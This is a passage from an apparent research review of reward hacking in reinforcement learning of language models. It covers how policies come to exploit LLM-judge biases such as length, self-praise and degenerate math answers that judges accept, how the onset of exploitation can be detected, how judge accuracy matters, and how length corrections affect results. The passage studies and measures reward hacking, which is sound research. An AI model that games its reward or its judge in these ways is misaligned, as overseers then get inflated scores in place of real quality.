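Wang and colleagues report one reference run per setting, so the 23-step gap between the tone and lexical onsets on HealthBench could easily be due to chance. Hacking began nearly 400 steps later in the self-praise run than in those two runs, a difference much too large for chance variation of around 23 steps to explain.

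### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, or two falls in a row | A held-out judge | Errors that both judges share, and small declines |
| Zero slope | A held-out judge, several answers per prompt and a measured feature | Features that nobody measured |
| CHERRL's onset rule | A known bias and a separate clean score | Every other bias |
| Agent that reads the log | Stored answers and training scores | Possibly gradual changes without a clear pattern |
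| Self-internalization gap | The rubric and the policy's probabilities | Flaws in the rubric |
| Share of outliers | A special reward model and answers from the starting model | Poor answers that look ordinary to that reward model |

CHERRL's rule is useful for testing detectors, but developers can't apply it to an ordinary run, where the judge's biases are unknown and mixed together. The methods that need neither a held-out judge nor a known bias are cheap enough to use throughout a run. They can't confirm alone that quality has stopped rising, so they are best used to choose which steps are worth paying for a held-out judge to score.

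Even without such a signal, developers can save money by scoring stored checkpoints in two rounds. A run with checkpoints every 25 steps from 0 to 400 has 17 to score. Developers could first score steps 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400. If step 200 scores highest, they could score the six remaining checkpoints between 100 and 300. At $58 per checkpoint, the earlier estimate for a strong judge, this costs about $640 instead of $990. This approach works if the held-out score has a single peak and the noise is small compared with the differences between first-round scores.

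## What makes the link break sooner or later

In CHERRL, where researchers add a known bias to the judge, hacking began at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another, although the bonus was the same size. Other experiments vary the judge's accuracy, how often it is retrained, or how the reward treats length. Most measure either when exploitation starts or how good the policy is at the end of training, so they give only indirect evidence about when length stops tracking quality.

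### Early association with good answers

Wang and colleagues suspected that a policy exploits a bias sooner if the favored feature already tends to appear in good answers. They tested this on answers from the first 60 steps, before hacking had begun in any run, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They then calculated

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers

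If 20 percent of successful answers have the feature, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 10 percent of unsuccessful answers have it, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association between the feature and success.

| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
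| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Over all six runs, the rank correlation is −0.83, but six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6 percent of the time. The ratios don't show that policies first exploit features of good answers, because the two highest are barely above 1, which means almost no association. The clearer pattern is that hacking began late when the feature was more common in bad answers, as self-praise was.

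Even that association seems too weak to explain such large differences in timing. Under the exponential tilt, a feature's log odds grow at a rate equal to the average score difference between answers with and without it. A feature unrelated to quality has an advantage of 0.5, the full bonus. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 35 percent of those with it do. If clean scores differ by a similar amount, 0.15, self-praise has an advantage of 0.35 and takes about 1.4 times as long to spread as a feature unrelated to quality with the same starting share. The self-praise onsets came four to seven times as late as the lexical and tone onsets. Self-praise may also have been rarer at the start.

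Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger bonuses. The table shows the steps at which the feature reached a given share of answers.

| Bonus | HealthBench, lexical: 20% → 60% | VerInstruct, format: 20% → 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 → 168 | 171 → 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 → 111 | 171 → 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 → 100 | 169 → 312 |

A larger bonus made the favored phrase spread sooner but made almost no difference to the favored format. The format may have been too hard for the policy. When asked directly for each pattern, the starting model produced the format in 66 percent of 300 attempts and the other patterns in 95 to 100 percent. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single difficult pattern.

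The paper's figures contradict its further conclusion that a lower odds ratio went with a later onset at every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, the format run had the higher ratio (0.88 against 0.79) and the later onset (step 316 against step 133). With a bonus of 1.0, the run with the higher ratio again had the later onset.

Long answers are common and easy to produce. Answers to the same prompt differ in length from the first step, so a judge's preference for longer ones can influence the first update. A policy may therefore start to exploit length sooner than a rare phrase or a rigid format.

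### How often the policy produces a pattern and the judge accepts it

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency directly. Their patterns were degenerate answers to math problems, which contain no solution but which some judges accept as correct. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two:

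exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

Each training step used 256 answers, so a pattern that appears in 4 percent of answers and fools the judge half the time produces about five undeserved rewards per step.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original 1.5-billion-parameter policy matched any of the 14 patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns so that each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then ran GRPO with seven judges.

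Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure was exploited after about half as many steps. By the time exploitation began, the pattern had typically been rewarded a few hundred times.

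Those fine-tuning sets were unusual because the patterns made up about a quarter of the examples. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues used only two patterns per run, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern while frequency or acceptance alone predicted the other. The predictions based on exposure, which they recorded before training, were correct in all six runs.

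A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on a fixed test, and the model it was built from was 93.3 percent accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted some degenerate answers much more often, but such errors have little effect on accuracy measured with ordinary answers.

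Prompt difficulty also mattered. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but in none of 12 runs on problems it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's advantages help explain this, because an undeserved reward changes the policy more when few other answers in the group succeed. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

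Difficulty may have the opposite effect on length, with easy prompts encouraging padding, though the experiment did not test this. A degenerate answer gains little where correct answers are common because it has to compete with them, but a padded answer can itself be correct. If all eight answers to an easy question are good, a judge's slight preference for longer ones may decide which of them the update favors.

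Exposure also predicts only the first pattern. In three of the four runs designed to separate exposure from acceptance, a second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Once most answers in a group contain the first pattern, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. By analogy, a policy that first exploits length might later exploit another feature, so measuring length alone could miss the change.

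### Judge accuracy

In the medical and science runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger training judge delayed or prevented the fall in the held-out panel's score. This suggests that developers should use an accurate judge. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) place less weight on judge accuracy in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks with expert-written rubrics. They screened 52 models as possible judges and selected 12. Three frontier models from different companies served as held-out judges. The table shows final scores on the harder HealthBench questions for some of the judges. F1 measures agreement with the held-out judges about which criteria an answer meets, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

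| Training judge | F1 | Qwen3-8B policy | Qwen3-1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Agreement helped identify the worst judge but did not rank the others. Gemma 4 26B was among the best judges. Averaged over the three subjects, the 8B policies trained with it scored within about one point of the best result on a 100-point scale. It cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded answers, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 as a held-out judge. Qwen3-8B had the same agreement as Gemma but failed badly as a judge, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why.

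The results for smaller policies are less encouraging. On a mixture of easier and harder HealthBench questions, the untrained 4B model scored 0.38, and training raised that score with only three of eight judges. With the weakest judge, the 1.7B policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

On PRBench, answers grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal tasks and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, regardless of the judge. By the end of training, the 5,000-token limit cut off between 35 and 96 percent of answers, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues cannot tell whether the added text was useful detail or padding, and they did not test specifically for reward hacking.

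The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the weak judge produced about 60 percent of the final HealthBench gain from training with the strong judge. The final score was four points lower, a smaller difference than some in the table above. The evidence of decoupling came from the scores at earlier checkpoints, the undeserved credit and the comparisons without a rubric, none of which Plesner and colleagues report.

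A cheap judge may also do less harm when extra text can lose points as well as earn them under the rubric. Plesner and colleagues trained directly on HealthBench's rubrics, where more than a fifth of the weight is on things an answer should avoid. That share was under a tenth in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used for medical training.

Their runs were also shorter, at about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench. The weak-judge medical run lasted 450 steps, and its panel score peaked at step 250. The shorter runs may have ended before any decline, though the step counts aren't directly comparable because batch size and learning rate affect how far each step moves a policy.

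The judges' average accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria, while Gemma 4 26B agreed with its held-out judges on 79 percent of the harder HealthBench criteria. It could help settle the question to have judges without a rubric compare checkpoints from throughout a PRBench run, ideally one repeated with a much higher length limit.

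### Updating the judge during training

A judge can become less accurate just because the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* shows how this can affect length. Its judge is a simple classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to be one of a set of examples, which came from GPT-5.1 despite the paper's title. The classifier uses eight features: length, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and five measures of topic.

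Answers grew far longer with a frozen judge than with one the researchers kept refitting to the policy's recent answers. The policy had first learned by supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, which averaged 532 tokens. The frozen judge gave longer answers higher scores, and by the end it ranked the policy's answers above real examples more than 90 percent of the time.

The updated-judge policy's answers would have to change in length by about 130 to 170 tokens on average to match the examples' length distribution, compared with 950 to 990 for the frozen-judge policy.

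The next table shows how often each policy beat the original chat model, with and without length among the judge's features.

| Starting policy and judge | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples, judge sees length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned on examples, length hidden | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original chat model, judge sees length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original chat model, length hidden | 83.2% | 84.6% |

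Updating the judge made a large difference only in the first row. When length was hidden from the judge, freezing it did little harm. Hiding length therefore worked about as well as updating the judge, although the win rates with and without length come from separate evaluations. Developers can't easily hide length from a language-model judge, because it takes the whole answer as input.

The starting policy also mattered. When training began from the original chat model, answers did not get much longer than the examples, even with a frozen judge that used length. The policy trained with the updated judge then won only 53 percent of direct comparisons with the policy trained with the frozen judge, instead of 84 percent, and an advantage that small could be chance. A judge's preference for length therefore doesn't always lead to runaway growth in answer length, even with the same features and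 training method.

### Correcting for length

Penalties and other corrections can shorten answers, but it is less clear whether they delay decoupling. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell. Most other studies compare policies only at the end of training, so they show how much a correction lowers final performance but not whether it moves the turning point.

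In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections with Llama-7B, which is now very outdated. The table shows how often simulated annotators preferred each policy to one trained with ordinary PPO, and gives mean lengths in tokens in parentheses. A dash means the paper reports no result, in several cases because training failed to raise the reward.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
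| Ordinary PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Starting model, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled reward | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| No updates from long answers | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 44% (72) |
| Preference data balanced by length | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Extra pairs with mismatched answers | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |

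Rescaling the reward shortened answers on WebGPT by 44 percent with no clear loss in preference. On RLCD, every change in the table lowered the win rate, even the two that did not shorten answers.

The researchers balanced the preference data on Stack by removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. The new reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 70 to 62 percent, yet its policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the same procedure barely reduced the correlation between length and reward, from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can still favor longer answers after its training data is balanced.

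Other corrections estimate how a reward model's scores depend on length and subtract the effect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found that this can leave the reward model with a bias toward shorter answers to the same prompt.

A correction can also reverse the judgment about which answers are good. In the invented group of four answers below, the fourth column shows each answer's quality minus the group's average. The fifth shows the same difference when each quality score is first divided by 1 + 0.3 × length / average length, nearly the same length factor that Li, Lou and colleagues used.

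| Answer | Quality | Length | Advantage from quality | Advantage with length factor | Advantage with bonus for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 600 | +0.030 | −0.038 | +0.030 |
| B | 0.70 | 400 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.010 |
| C | 0.72 | 300 | +0.010 | +0.040 | up to +0.031 |
| D | 0.68 | 300 | −0.030 | +0.007 | −0.030 |

With the length factor, training discourages the best answer and encourages the worst. The last column uses the brevity bonus from Weng and colleagues. Only C qualifies, because it is shorter than A, the only other answer of above-average quality. The bonus is larger when the above-average answers are close in quality, and it cannot turn a negative advantage positive.

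Such reversals occur mainly with graded scores. In stored answers, the length factor reversed about 12 percent of advantages, but only 0.3 percent when the researchers reduced the same rewards to pass or fail. Length penalties that work on math problems with right and wrong answers may therefore do more damage on open-ended questions.

The next table compares the two corrections with ordinary training after 1,000 steps. Token counts include the model's reasoning.

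| Policy | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| with length factor | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |
| with bonus for brevity | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, ordinary training | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 |
| with length factor | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 4,780 |
| with bonus for brevity | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 |

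The bonus for brevity cut length by about a third and lowered scores by roughly one point on IFBench and on hard prompts, while creative writing improved slightly. The length factor lowered scores by up to ten points for a similar reduction in length. The Qwen3-4B figures are averages of three training runs, but each GLM figure comes from a single run.

In Li, Lou and colleagues' own experiments, the length factor had done almost no harm to performance, matching or beating ordinary GRPO. The two studies used different training data and algorithms, so how much a correction hurts performance probably depends on the setup as well as the formula.

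The bonus works partly because it prevents reversals and partly because it adjusts to the differences in quality within each group. When Weng and colleagues gave it a fixed strength, no advantage changed sign, but the Qwen3-4B policy kept only 82 percent of the average gain from ordinary training, compared with 102 percent for the full method. GPT-4.1 judged the answers for hard prompts and creative writing. If it favors longer answers, as many judges do, it may have underrated the shortened ones.
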